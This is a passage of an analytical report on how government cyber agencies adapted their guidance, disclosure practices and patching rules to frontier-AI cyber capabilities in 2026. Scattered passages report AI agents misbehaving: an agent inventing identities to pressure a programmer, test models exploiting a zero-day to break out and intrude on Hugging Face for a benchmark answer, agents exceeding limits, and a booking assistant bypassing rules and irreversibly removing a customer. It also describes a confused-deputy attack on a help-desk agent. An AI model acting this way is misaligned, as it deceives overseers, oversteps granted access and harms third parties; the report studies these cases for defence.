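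The agencies' weak point was preparation. No cyber agency appears in the PHP Foundation's account of how the flaws were found and repaired between August and October. If governments first heard of the flaws from the leak, they had less than a day to find every server that ran PHP, which is often hidden inside other products. A private notice in early October that an important PHP update was coming would have helped them list those servers in advance. But more people would then have known about the update, and the consultant's post shows that an embargo notice can be lost after information is passed on only a few times.

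### Weaknesses in cryptography

Disclosure is harder when the weakness lies in a cryptographic method, because no single vendor can fix it. Thousands of products may use the same method, and replacing it can take years. Meanwhile, a spy agency can record encrypted messages and read them once it knows how to exploit the weakness.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government in 2026 that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography. In early December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and to limit further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December did not announce a pause. It said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that the companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding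 safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) argues against slowing the research. Goldwasser favours careful disclosure, but thinks nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The PHP case supports this, because three teams reported the same underlying problem within two weeks. Two of them, Calif and Wiz, had used the same model, which attackers could also try.

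The NSA's request makes more sense if the danger is that details leak before replacements are ready. But companies can keep details secret without stopping the research, and they need it to learn which replacements are safe. A pause would also leave the research to any foreign laboratory that continued it.

An allied government could learn of a weakness in encryption from the NSA, from companies that know about it, or by finding it independently. The NSA has a strong reason to tell its Five Eyes partners, who protect shared secrets with the same kinds of encryption, but less reason to tell Brazil. If it restricted the finding to Americans, even the British could keep using a method the US government knew was weak. The companies could tell allied governments themselves if American law and their agreements with the US government allowed it.

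Allies also have reason to wonder about the NSA's motives, because reading foreign communications is part of its job. Documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had deliberately weakened a method of generating random numbers that it had promoted. NIST removed the method from its recommendations in 2014.

### Disclosing a flaw or keeping it

An agency that both defends networks and breaks into them faces the same conflict over ordinary vulnerabilities. If GCHQ finds a flaw in a router, it can tell the maker and protect British homes, or keep quiet and use the flaw against a foreign ministry. Once the maker releases a patch, the foreign ministry can install it too, so GCHQ can't do both for long.

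A country's decision to keep a software flaw secret can harm its allies. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published an NSA exploit for a Microsoft Windows flaw that the United States had chosen to keep secret. Microsoft had released a patch the month before, but many organisations had not installed it. In May the WannaCry malware used the exploit to spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals.

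Governments have set up reviews to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. Intelligence, military and civilian departments consider how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it is for intelligence. The NSA provides the secretariat. GCHQ described a similar British process in 2018. It starts from the presumption that disclosure is best, and reviewers reconsider each flaw they keep secret at least once a year.

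The British process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw leaves out those that a foreign partner has already reviewed and then shared with the UK, and agreements with foreign partners can restrict what the US discloses. If the NSA keeps a router flaw secret and shares it with GCHQ, the UK may therefore be unable to warn its own companies. A response team outside the intelligence services has less of a conflict of interest. CERT Polska, for example, belongs to a research institute, so a researcher who reports a flaw to it has less reason to fear that intelligence services will keep it secret.

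AI could overwhelm these reviews. The American process disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in 2023, according to an unclassified US intelligence report that does not give the number kept secret. Mythos Preview found seven times the disclosed number in one browser. A board of senior officials cannot debate hundreds of flaws one by one, so governments will need a rule for most of them, and the obvious choice is to disclose them.

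AI also makes a vulnerability that an agency withholds less likely to stay secret. The RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of a stock of secret vulnerabilities within a year. At that rate, about 84% would still be undisclosed after three years (0.943³ ≈ 0.84). If AI raised the yearly rate to a hypothetical 50%, only 12.5% would be. The original estimate also leaves out attackers who find a flaw and don't disclose it. As the rate rises, a secret flaw becomes less useful to the agency and puts its own country's networks at greater risk. An agency with a strong model can also find a replacement more easily, so it loses less each time it reports a flaw to the software's maker.

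## What the agencies publish together

A patch protects only the networks where someone installs it, so cyber agencies also put a lot of work into public advice. Agencies from several countries often issue this advice jointly. In 2026, Five Eyes agencies published a guide to adopting AI agents, a guide to using AI for defence and a short warning to business leaders. The warning, issued on 22 June, also contained a forecast of how soon AI would transform cyber operations.

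### How agencies produce joint guidance

One agency normally takes the lead. Australia's ASD led the guide to AI agents and published the main copy, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The NSA (2026) announced that it was joining ASD and described the other signatories as "co-sealing" the guide, meaning adding their official seals. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* also describes joining the Australians. The guide itself, however, calls all six agencies co-authors. Each agency then publicised it at home. The NSA's notice is dated 30 April, while CISA (2026) and New Zealand's NCSC, in its *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), announced the guide on 1 May.

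The least documented step is the one between the first draft and publication, when partners comment on the text. ENISA published the dates when it circulated and edited its paper on frontier AI, but the Five Eyes agencies release no such history. The best public record is for a 2023 guide to building secure software. After publishing the first version, the agencies asked for feedback and planned listening sessions, according to FST Media's *ACSC releases recommendations for software vendors to adopt secure practices*. That October, CISA and 17 other organisations published a new version with contributions from companies, according to CISA's *JCDC Success Stories*.

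No agency has said who led the June warning. The copy on the Australian site mostly uses the spellings "organization" and "defence" together, as is usual in Canada, so Canadian officials may have written the draft. This is weak evidence, since six offices presumably edited the text.

Agencies now routinely publish advisories together. In 2024, CISA issued more than 90% of its cybersecurity advisories with partners, including new ones such as Estonia, Poland and Ukraine, according to its *United cyber defense model operational collaboration*. *A Co-Authorship Network Analysis of Joint Cybersecurity Advisories (2024–2025)* (Canbaz et al., 2025) examined nine joint advisories and found 442 ties between 41 agencies, with CISA and the FBI as the main hubs. If each tie is a different pair, 54% of the 820 possible pairs had co-signed at least one of the advisories.

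A single advisory with 25 signatories creates 300 pairs of agencies, so a high number of pairs doesn't necessarily mean close cooperation. *Co-Author Network of Cybersecurity Advisories* (2025) also took all nine of its advisories from CISA's own archive, so CISA was bound to look central. Counting signatures also can't distinguish an agency that wrote half the text from one that only approved it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD Annual Report 2024–25* groups the joint products that ASD led together with those it only contributed to.

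### What a signature means

An agency that co-signs guidance recommends it to its own public, so a company with offices in Sydney and Toronto can follow one set of recommendations in both. But joint guidance creates no legal duties, and the guide to AI agents disclaims liability for any loss from relying on it.

Signing a guide doesn't bind an agency's own practice either. In the same guide, the six agencies advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. But the UK's NCSC, one of the six, wants to build a national defence system called Cyber Shield, according to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*. The system's AI agents would find vulnerabilities at machine speed and later move towards repairing them automatically. Defending a country's networks is not a low-risk task. The NCSC could fairly answer that it has more expertise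 than an ordinary company, but the guide gives companies no way to judge when they have enough expertise to do the same.

On 15 July 2026, CISA and the NSA, with agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and the UK, published guidance on coordinated disclosure, according to TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox*. Australia, Canada and New Zealand did not sign it, but this alone is no reason to think they object to coordinated disclosure.

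### The three documents

| Document | Audience | Main claim | Main advice | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 1 May | Organisations that build or run AI agents | Agents bring risks beyond those of ordinary software | Give agents few permissions and have people approve high-impact actions | Invented scenarios and public security frameworks |
| *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, 27 May, joint from 12 August | Heads of security and other senior security staff | AI can speed up defence but cannot replace basic security | Test tools on your own network and automate only reversible actions | Invented scenarios, official guidance, a UK forecast and an industry report |
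| Statement by the six agency heads, 22 June | Boards and executives | AI will transform attack and defence within months | Take five basic security measures and use AI for defence | None |

*Careful adoption* was the Five Eyes' first guidance specifically on AI agents, according to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026). The agencies warn about excessive permissions, insecure designs, unexpected behaviour, faults that spread between connected agents, and decisions that nobody can trace.

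The agencies' most practical advice is about permissions. Suppose the water utility lets an AI agent on its help desk reset any password. A stranger emails to say that the administrator is locked out, and the agent uses its permissions to reset the administrator's password for someone who has no right to change it. The agencies call this a "confused deputy". If the utility followed their advice, the agent could reset passwords only for ordinary accounts, its own login would expire after each job, and a person would have to approve any change to an administrator's account.

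The agencies also warned that agents may deceive people or behave differently when someone is testing them. They wrote that some systems had already shown strategic deception but did not name them, so readers could not check how often it happened or under what conditions. An incident at AISI in July, in which an agent invented identities to press a programmer into accepting its code, supported the warning. The guide recommends human approval before an agent sends data out of a network. AISI's testers had not required this because they wanted to see what the models would do unaided, and constant approvals would have spoiled the test.

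The guide tells organisations to assess regularly whether their AI agents can get around safeguards, but the agencies also admit that gaps in current tests make reliable validation "nearly impossible". An ordinary company is unlikely to overcome those gaps. This is a good argument for limiting an agent's permissions, because a company does not need to test how an agent would use a permission it does not have.

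The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) first published *Opportunities* on 27 May, without naming any partner. On 12 August, New Zealand's NCSC released it as joint guidance, *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (NCSC-NZ, 2026), and listed the Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies as co-authors. New Zealand's summary still includes advice to follow "the ISM", which in the original is Australia's Information Security Manual, so the partners may have adopted the text with few changes.

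No US agency is on the list, and neither the New Zealand announcement nor the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on opportunities for artificial intelligence in cyber defence* gives a reason. US agencies were still working with their partners, since they signed the June statement and the July disclosure guidance. CISA may have lacked staff or preferred to write its own advice after the June executive order required it to help hospitals and banks obtain security tools. No public evidence favors one explanation over the other.

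The partners joined 11 weeks after the Australians published. AISI estimated that models' time horizons double every 4.7 months, so the delay lasted more than half a doubling period. It probably did little harm here, because advice on how to test and supervise tools goes out of date more slowly than a forecast.

The most useful part of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* is a list of questions that buyers should ask companies selling AI security tools. They cover how much a tool improves detection or response times in real use, which features already work and which are only planned. The paper includes no such measurements. For the threat from AI, it refers readers to the UK forecast of May 2025, although that forecast predates Mythos Preview.

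The two guides are also hard to reconcile on one point. *Careful adoption* says never to give an agent broad access, especially to sensitive data. Less than four weeks later, the Australians gave as a good example a model with "relatively broad permissions" that studies an organisation's accounts, systems and vulnerabilities to find routes an attacker could take. They may have meant a model that can analyse but not act. Even so, anyone who broke into it would learn the organisation's weaknesses.

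### The "months" forecast

In the much shorter June statement, the six agency heads asked leaders to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install patches faster, deal with software its maker no longer supports, tighten access to critical systems, and rehearse their response to an attack. They predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the copy published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre.

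The agencies did not say what would count as a transformation, whose expectations they meant or how likely they thought it was. The UK's NCSC had used standard phrases for probability in its earlier forecasts, but the joint statement has none. Journalists therefore reported different predictions. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away* that dangerous models were months from public release. Computer Weekly reported in *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) that attacks might be months away. The American Bankers Association told its members in ABA Banking Journal's *‘Five Eyes’ nations warn AI cybersecurity threats only months out* (2026) that organisations had only months to prepare.

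Testing the forecast requires a deadline and events that outsiders can observe. Twelve months is a reasonable limit, because after that people would normally speak of years. The forecast would then be right if three things happened by 22 June 2027:

- a model clearly beat a prediction that experts had made in advance
- AI agents did much of the work in successful attacks in several countries
- defenders found and repaired vulnerabilities much faster than before

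On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two models had solved Zero Energy, a range it had expected no model released that year to solve. By then, the prediction about attacks had largely come true, with the ARTEX incidents in the United States and the apparently AI-assisted attacks on Canada and the European Commission, though it is uncertain how much of the work agents did in each attack. Defence had changed less because checking and repairing flaws was still slow.

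Within six months, the agencies were therefore right about models' abilities and mostly right about attacks, but it is still unclear whether they were right about defence. The forecast was not especially bold, because attackers had already used Claude to run most of an espionage campaign in 2025. AISI had also published a trend in which the length of task that models could complete doubled every 4.7 months. If that trend held, the length would grow about 2.2-fold between the statement and 1 December (2^(5.3/4.7) ≈ 2.2), so anyone who extended the trend would also have expected large changes within months.

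### Old advice, new urgency

Raphael Satter of Reuters called the statement "light on details" and said it mostly restated core security advice. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* likewise said the advice had hardly changed in decades, and noted that the agencies cited no secret sources or methods for their forecast. Much of their reasoning matched what outside experts had been saying for months.

The agencies anticipated the complaint about old advice, writing in the statement that the actions "are not new, but are now urgent". Simple arithmetic supports the urgency. Suppose the water utility takes 14 days to install a patch and attackers need 10 days after its release to write an exploit, which leaves the utility exposed for four days. If AI lets the attackers finish in one day, the utility is exposed for 13 days, even though it works as fast as before. To get back to four days of exposure,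 it would have to install the patch within five days.

The utility still needs the staff to do this. Vaughan Shanks, who runs the Australian security company Cydarm, said defenders had never lacked urgency and the real problem was a "resourcing gap", according to Information Age's *Call to action Five Eyes wants AI in your security stack*. He wanted government to set targets in law and let companies decide how to meet them. In a survey by the security company CybaVerse, 68% of respondents worried their organisations could not cope with more patches, according to Professional Security's *Five Eyes on AI*. Security companies like these benefit when others spend more on security, but small organisations do often lack people to install updates.

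The agencies addressed the statement to the people who control budgets. Board members who ignore their own head of security may listen to six agency heads, particularly since some in the industry saw a change of tone from partners that used to share less in public (Tarre, 2026, *Five Eyes AI cyber warning prompts calls for faster defence*). Stephanie Crowe, head of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, was more hopeful than the statement she had signed. She said defenders already had the tools they needed (iTnews, *“Must act now” to counter AI-borne cyber attacks*).

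The lack of detail is harder to defend. The agencies told leaders to patch faster but did not say how fast. Yet earlier that month CISA had cut the deadline for US federal agencies to deal with serious vulnerabilities to three days, citing AI, Satter reported. Companies could have used that as a target. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), published two weeks after the statement, sorts its advice into immediate, short-term, medium-term and long-term actions. The joint text may have been vague because six agencies had to agree on every line or wanted it to fit on three pages.

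The advice to use AI for defence also came at an awkward time, during the US suspension of foreigners' access to Anthropic's strongest models.

### What the agencies could say without revealing secrets

The statement had no sources. Protecting intelligence does not explain this, because the agencies could have cited good evidence that was already public. The AI Security Institute had published research showing rapid progress by AI agents in realistic attacks. Google had also reported an attacker who seemed to have used a zero-day exploit developed with AI, according to Information Age. The agencies could also have given a probability and a date for their forecast, as the UK's NCSC had done in 2025.

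Figures from the agencies' own investigations are more sensitive. Suppose the six agencies had announced that they knew of 12 AI-run attacks in the past year. A foreign intelligence service that had carried out 200 would learn that most of them had gone unnoticed. Publishing a rounded total several months late would reduce that risk but not remove it.

When a warning leaves out even the public evidence, readers can't tell whether the agencies know something alarming or have only read the same test results as everyone else. If the agencies publish several such warnings and little happens, boards will have no way to recognise the one that rests on better information.

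### Whether anyone acts on the advice

Two days after the statement appeared, ABA Banking Journal passed the five actions on to American banks. But no public study shows whether banks or other organisations acted differently afterwards. In its notice about *Careful adoption*, CISA asks readers to fill in an anonymous survey, which might show whether they liked the guide but could not prove that they had followed it.

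A general appeal to private companies to replace old systems may not achieve much if government bodies' own conduct is any guide. In the year to June 2025, only 35% of Australian federal bodies reported to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) at least half of the cyber incidents they had observed, according to iTnews' *Government entities not reporting cyber incidents to ASD*. The figure comes from ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2026), whose survey excluded only two of the 194 government entities. These results predate the statement and concern reporting, not patching.

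Organisations seem to respond better to specific instructions. During the PHP emergency in October 2026, several governments took websites offline within about a day, as their agencies had suggested. The warning named one product, one action and the time the patch would be ready. The flaw had been widely reported by then, however, so some owners would probably have acted without official advice.

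An agency could measure the effect of its warnings with a simple experiment. It could send a letter about exposed login pages to 200 utilities chosen at random from a list of 400, and to the other 200 two weeks later. Before sending the second batch, it would scan the internet to see which pages were still reachable. Suppose 40% of the first group had taken theirs offline, compared with 30% of the second. The standard error of that 10-point difference is:

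√((0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 200) ≈ 0.047

The true effect would then probably lie between 1 and 19 percentage points. That range would suggest that the letter worked, but it is too wide to show how well. Delaying a general reminder like the June statement by two weeks would do little harm, but an agency could not justify delaying a warning about an attack already under way.

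## How guidance changes as models improve

Advice about frontier AI can go out of date within months, so cyber agencies have to keep revising it. Australia's ASD is the easiest to follow because it dates its pages and usually names the event that led to each one. Between April and August 2026, it published at least seven pieces of national advice on frontier AI, besides the documents it issued with its Five Eyes partners.

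| Date in 2026 | What prompted it | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April | Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview | Patch every day, even minor flaws |
| 30 April or 8 May | AISI's tests and newer models such as GPT-5.5 | Basic security is necessary but no longer enough |
| 6 July | No event named | Boards should accept short outages as a price of fast patching |
| 13 July | Better harnesses | Defenders can do well without the strongest models |
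| 24 July | OpenAI's models got into another company's systems during a test | Little, but ASD now had a real example of agents exceeding their limits |
| 5 August | Joint work with the company directors' institute | Directors should examine their reliance on AI suppliers |
| 11 August | A news report about an agent in a gym's booking system | Advice for individuals who use agents |

### From a company's claims to a foreign test

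When the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote its note of 9 April, it had little evidence beyond Anthropic's own account of Mythos Preview. It still advised organisations to disconnect systems that don't need outside access, install patches every day, use AI to check their code before release, and build networks in layers so that one failure doesn't expose everything.

By the time of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's next update, AISI had published its tests of Mythos Preview. The Centre called them the first independent assessment of the model and repeated AISI's main finding, that Mythos Preview was not dramatically better than earlier models at individual tasks but was the first to link them into a complete attack. It also cited Mozilla's work on Firefox, and researchers who had used cheap open-weight models to reproduce many of Mythos Preview's techniques for finding vulnerabilities.

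The update's page gives the date as 30 April, but ASD's list of news items and its July update both give 8 May. Either way, a British test influenced Australian advice within about a month. AISI had published the results, so ASD did not need a secret channel to get them. The episode is one of the few documented cases of a country relying on an ally's test of a model to advise its own public.

ASD changed two of its judgements. It no longer thought it safe to assume that attackers would trail the best models by many months. It also told organisations that basic security would not be enough, and that they would also need AI for defence and, in some areas, new ways of working. Its recommended actions hardly changed, and ASD said events had confirmed its original advice. It promised to keep monitoring frontier AI "in close consultation with Five Eyes partners", but did not say what the partners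 would do or how often.

The judgement about attackers' delay was partly right. Help Net Security reported that in December the NCSC, citing AISI, put the lag of open-weight models at four to six months. But the researchers had reproduced the ability to find flaws, and AISI's tests covered more than that.

ASD also concluded that existing defences still slow AI attacks, but AISI's tests supported this poorly. ASD based the conclusion on Mythos Preview often failing to get further in more complex or segmented networks, especially between office and industrial systems. However, AISI's ranges had no active defenders, and Mythos Preview finished the industrial range in three of ten runs in the next round of tests. ASD did not revisit this conclusion in its July update.

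### What ASD learned from companies and accidents

In its July update on harnesses, ASD (2026) called its advice "largely unchanged" but added that a good harness running mid-tier models can achieve results comparable to those of the best models. This matters to any country without access to the strongest models. As evidence, ASD cited CyberGym, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software, and described five harnesses, including one from Microsoft that coordinates more than 100 specialised agents.

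ASD consulted Anthropic, Cisco, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Four of the five harnesses it described came from those companies. They know the subject well, but they benefit when a government agency tells the public to adopt such tools.

Later evidence supports the claim more strongly for finding flaws than for attacking networks. CERT Polska found serious flaws in MikroTik's routers with GPT-5.5-cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which was the strongest model by the end of the year. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on Zero Energy, while both Astra models succeeded in the same harness. A better harness might have helped GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI didn't try one.

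The note of 24 July followed an accident at OpenAI, which was testing the maximum cyber ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, with their usual safeguards off. To get the benchmark's solution, the models exploited a zero-day in third-party software that OpenAI hosted, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models. ASD (2026) said the incident reinforced its existing advice to give agents few permissions, isolate them and have people approve risky actions. Four days later, agents that AISI was testing also went outside their limits.

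ASD wrote its August guide for boards with the Australian Institute of Company Directors. The institute introduced it by quoting the Five Eyes agencies' warning that the timeline was months. ASD (2026) suggests questions for directors to ask managers, such as which assumptions in the company's risk assessments AI might have invalidated. It also tells directors to consider who owns or controls their AI suppliers abroad. The June suspension of Anthropic's strongest models was an obvious example of this risk, though ASD did not mention it.

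The reminder in mid-August concerned a much smaller accident. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes how an AI assistant, asked to book gym classes, changed the booking system to reserve them earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. ABC News reported the incident on 10 August, and ASD had issued the reminder by the next day. ASD told individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks, which was similar to the advice for organisations in the Five Eyes guide in May.

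ASD cited no tests of its own in these updates, so it could respond quickly, but only to what AISI, companies and journalists had chosen to publish. Its annual threat report of 27 October did include some of its own figures. ASD had issued more than 4,400 warnings of potentially malicious activity in a year, 80% more than the year before, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat*. ASD's report called AI the "defining force" of the year, but better detection can also increase the number of warnings.

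### The first responses in Singapore and New Zealand

Singapore and New Zealand published their first advice within 16 days of the Mythos announcement, before they had much independent evidence. In its advisory of 15 April, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore said it saw no sign that anyone was misusing the new abilities. The advisory separated urgent steps from longer-term ones. The urgent steps were to fix every critical or high-severity flaw on internet-facing systems, require a second proof of identity from administrators, and protect or disconnect the unfinished systems that developers use for testing.

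On 23 April, New Zealand's NCSC mainly gave senior leaders questions to ask their security staff, such as how the organisation would manage if it had to install patches more often. The NCSC told technical staff to "patch frequently", starting with systems exposed to the internet, and said that effective security controls remained the best defence.

The three countries agreed on most points, but they were all reacting to the same news about Mythos Preview, so their agreement adds little confidence in the advice. They differed in how much disruption they asked organisations to accept. ASD asked organisations to consider installing every patch, however minor the flaw, and to rethink how long they spent testing patches. Singapore urged quick action only on serious flaws and still advised testing patches on an isolated system first.

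New Zealand followed on 18 June with NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026), a guide for network defenders. A one-page plan with a similar title, NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI*, warns that the time attackers need to exploit a flaw is falling "from days to hours". Its instructions on fixing vulnerabilities match ASD's August guide for boards word for word, and those on secure settings are nearly the same. The agencies evidently share text as well as conclusions, although New Zealand labels "short-term" what ASD calls an immediate priority.

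### British advice after attacks and after a test

The UK's NCSC changed its advice more in response to attacks than to a test. On 24 November it published an eight-point plan against ARTEX and similar tools, which Infosecurity Magazine summarised. Several points dealt with how AI agents behave, and advised websites to limit how many requests one account can send, set challenges that are hard for automated tools to pass, and remove useful details from error messages.

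The water utility can easily apply the advice on error messages to its login program. If the program returns "code field missing" after a failed request, an agent learns what to change on its next attempt, but if it returns only "request failed", the agent has to guess. Ireland's cyber agency similarly advised using decoys, because agents that prioritize speed over stealth will probably touch them, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026).

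A week later, after AISI's results on Zero Energy, the NCSC's Peter Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Help Net Security reported that he also advised them to take old systems offline if they can't patch or monitor them, and to assume until then that attackers may already be inside. Haigh acknowledged that only the urgency of the advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026).

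Defenders can study records of an attack to learn attackers' habits and exploit them. AISI's test showed that two models could take over a well-protected network, but it did not show which extra defence would have stopped them. The NCSC therefore had good reason to issue a warning in December but little new to recommend.

### How fast to patch

Patching advice is the easiest to trace because nearly every agency gave it and several changed their wording. ASD began in April with a "patch every day mentality". It included minor flaws because attackers can combine several of them into a serious attack, and because the people who rate the severity of flaws may not keep up with the number that AI finds.

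In its next update, ASD told organisations only to patch "promptly". On 6 July, the Australian Cyber Security Centre again recommended rapid patching for flaws of every severity, but only in internet-facing services. It recommended automatic patching where the risk of a bad patch was low or the patch was easy to reverse. The August guide for boards recommended patching within "risk-based timeframes", which each organisation would set for itself.

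The United States set a number. On 10 June, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, partly because AI may shorten the time between a patch and its exploitation. Federal agencies must now rank each vulnerability by four facts:

- whether people can reach the affected machine from the internet
- whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities
- whether attackers can automate the exploit
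- how much control a successful attack would give them

The three-day deadline applies only to a flaw that meets all four conditions for the highest risk, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). Agencies can defer work on lower-risk flaws. In certain cases they must also check whether an attacker got in before the patch, since patching doesn't remove an intruder.

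CISA and ASD disagreed about how urgently to patch minor flaws. Suppose one flaw in a utility's program reveals which usernames exist, and another allows unlimited password guesses. Each might get a low rating, but together they could let an attacker in, which supports ASD's view. But if the utility has only two technicians and they spend Monday on 40 minor patches, they may not reach the dangerous one until Tuesday. CISA's ranking prevents that delay. ASD's approach works best where patching is automatic, because an extra patch then takes little staff time.

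In December, Haigh asked British organisations to deal with vulnerabilities in internet-facing systems "within hours, not days". This was the shortest timeframe in the series, but the timeframes had not shortened steadily. CISA's three-day deadline in June was longer than the daily patching ASD advised in April, because agencies must be able to meet a legal deadline, while advice can describe an ideal.

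The PHP emergency in October exposed a weakness in CISA's rule. CISA listed the flaws five days after the patches came out. An agency that waited for the listing and then took all three days allowed would have finished patching eight days after the patches came out and 12 days after the first attempted attack that Amazon recorded. Wiley noted that CISA's guidance does not cover flaws that attackers are using before CISA lists them, or flaws that have no patch.

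Patching deadlines are meant to prevent break-ins, and even patching within hours does not stop an intruder who is already inside. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that the security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. Once an attacker is in, the defender has to rely on monitoring and on barriers between machines.

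### What faster patching costs

An organisation that installs patches sooner has less time to find out whether they break something. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals.

A calculation shows when testing is worth the wait. Suppose that one patch in 100 would stop the water utility's login program for ten hours, and that four days of testing would catch every bad patch. Installing without testing then costs an average of 0.1 hours of downtime per patch. If an attack would disable the program for 200 hours, and q is the chance of such an attack on each day without the patch, waiting four days costs an average of about:

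4 × q × 200 = 800q hours

The two expected losses are equal when the daily risk, q, is 0.1/800, or 1 in 8,000. For a minor flaw on a machine with no internet connection, the risk may be far lower, so the utility should test first. For a login page that attackers already know how to exploit, the risk might be 1 in 100. By waiting, the utility would then lose an average of eight hours, 80 times as much as by skipping the test. AI raises q for many flaws, so it makes sense to install more patches untested. If a bad patch could stop the pumps as well as the login program, the utility would have much more reason to wait.

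The number of patches is also rising. Microsoft's June 2026 release fixed 206 vulnerabilities, its most on record, as ASD noted in its harness update. If a company used all the affected products and each fix had an independent 1% chance of causing a fault, the company would have an 87% chance of at least one fault that month (1 − 0.99²⁰⁶ ≈ 0.87).

ASD was unusually open about this downside in its July guidance. It told boards to accept more risk of short outages and bad patches on internet-facing services, and less risk of an attack on software that its maker no longer supports. The board should make this choice because technicians usually get the blame when an untested patch breaks the customer website, so they will keep testing until the board agrees to that risk.

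Suppliers can also make the choice easier. ASD advises buying from companies that release security patches separately from new features, because a small patch has fewer ways to go wrong. It also suggests using cloud services, where the provider does the patching. That can be faster, but a bad patch may affect every customer at once.

### Advice and binding rules

Agencies can publish advice within days, but most binding rules take months or years. ASD published its first note two days after the Mythos announcement. CISA issued its directive 64 days after the announcement and gave federal agencies 180 days to comply, until 7 December 2026. If AISI's trend of doubling every 4.7 months held, the length of task that models could complete more than tripled in the eight months between the announcement and that deadline (2^(8/4.7) ≈ 3.3).

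Once such a rule exists, however, an agency can apply it quickly. CISA could list the PHP flaws with a deadline without issuing a new directive. The rule also affects companies. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, told suppliers to adopt matching rules by the same day in December. CISA can't require other companies to do this, but its acting director encouraged them to, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

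The Australian Signals Directorate published new editions of its Information Security Manual, which iTnews describes as mandatory for government agencies, in December 2025 and in March and June 2026. The March edition added a rule that boards must answer for how their organisations use AI. The June edition listed the use of "suitable" AI models to detect attacks and test systems as a standard control, according to IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* (2026). That edition also applied the rules for software developers to AI systems that write code.

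The manual can change this fast partly because it leaves many decisions to departments. The June edition does not define what makes a model suitable, so an auditor would have trouble telling whether a department had complied. ASD's *Information security manual March 2026 changes* (2026) also explains that controls should be proportionate to an organisation's size and complexity, which gives each department more discretion.

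The Essential Eight, ASD's list of basic measures such as patching and backups, changes much more slowly. ASD (2026) consulted on a replacement from 15 June to 12 July. The new Essentials series will have separate chapters for office IT, cloud services and industrial systems, and perhaps one for AI agents, according to iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*. All IT Services (2026) quoted Chris Horlyck of the Australian Cyber Security Centre as expecting to start phasing out the old list after about 12 months and retire it after 24. AISI's trend would imply about a 34-fold increase over 24 months, but nobody knows whether it will last that long.

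Updating guidance slowly has advantages. Departments write contracts and train staff around a list of security measures, and they could not rebuild their systems each time a company releases a model. Many are already behind, as audits have found few government bodies even partly compliant with the Essential Eight years after it became compulsory for them, according to Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight cybersecurity guidance*.

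US federal rules have had a similar weakness. CISA's earlier 2021 directive required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise those that missed the deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Tenable (2026), which sells tools for finding vulnerabilities, cites Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. A shorter deadline alone will not make organisations faster if they were already falling behind.

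Australian ministers also announced legislation on 10 November that would require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluations and report incidents rapidly, with a new regulator to enforce this. If Parliament passes such a law, Australia will depend less on what companies choose to tell it. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the plan has no start date and does not yet define which models it covers. On 10 November, the government also released the recommendations of a review of another accident, in which an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website.

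### Whether the basics are enough

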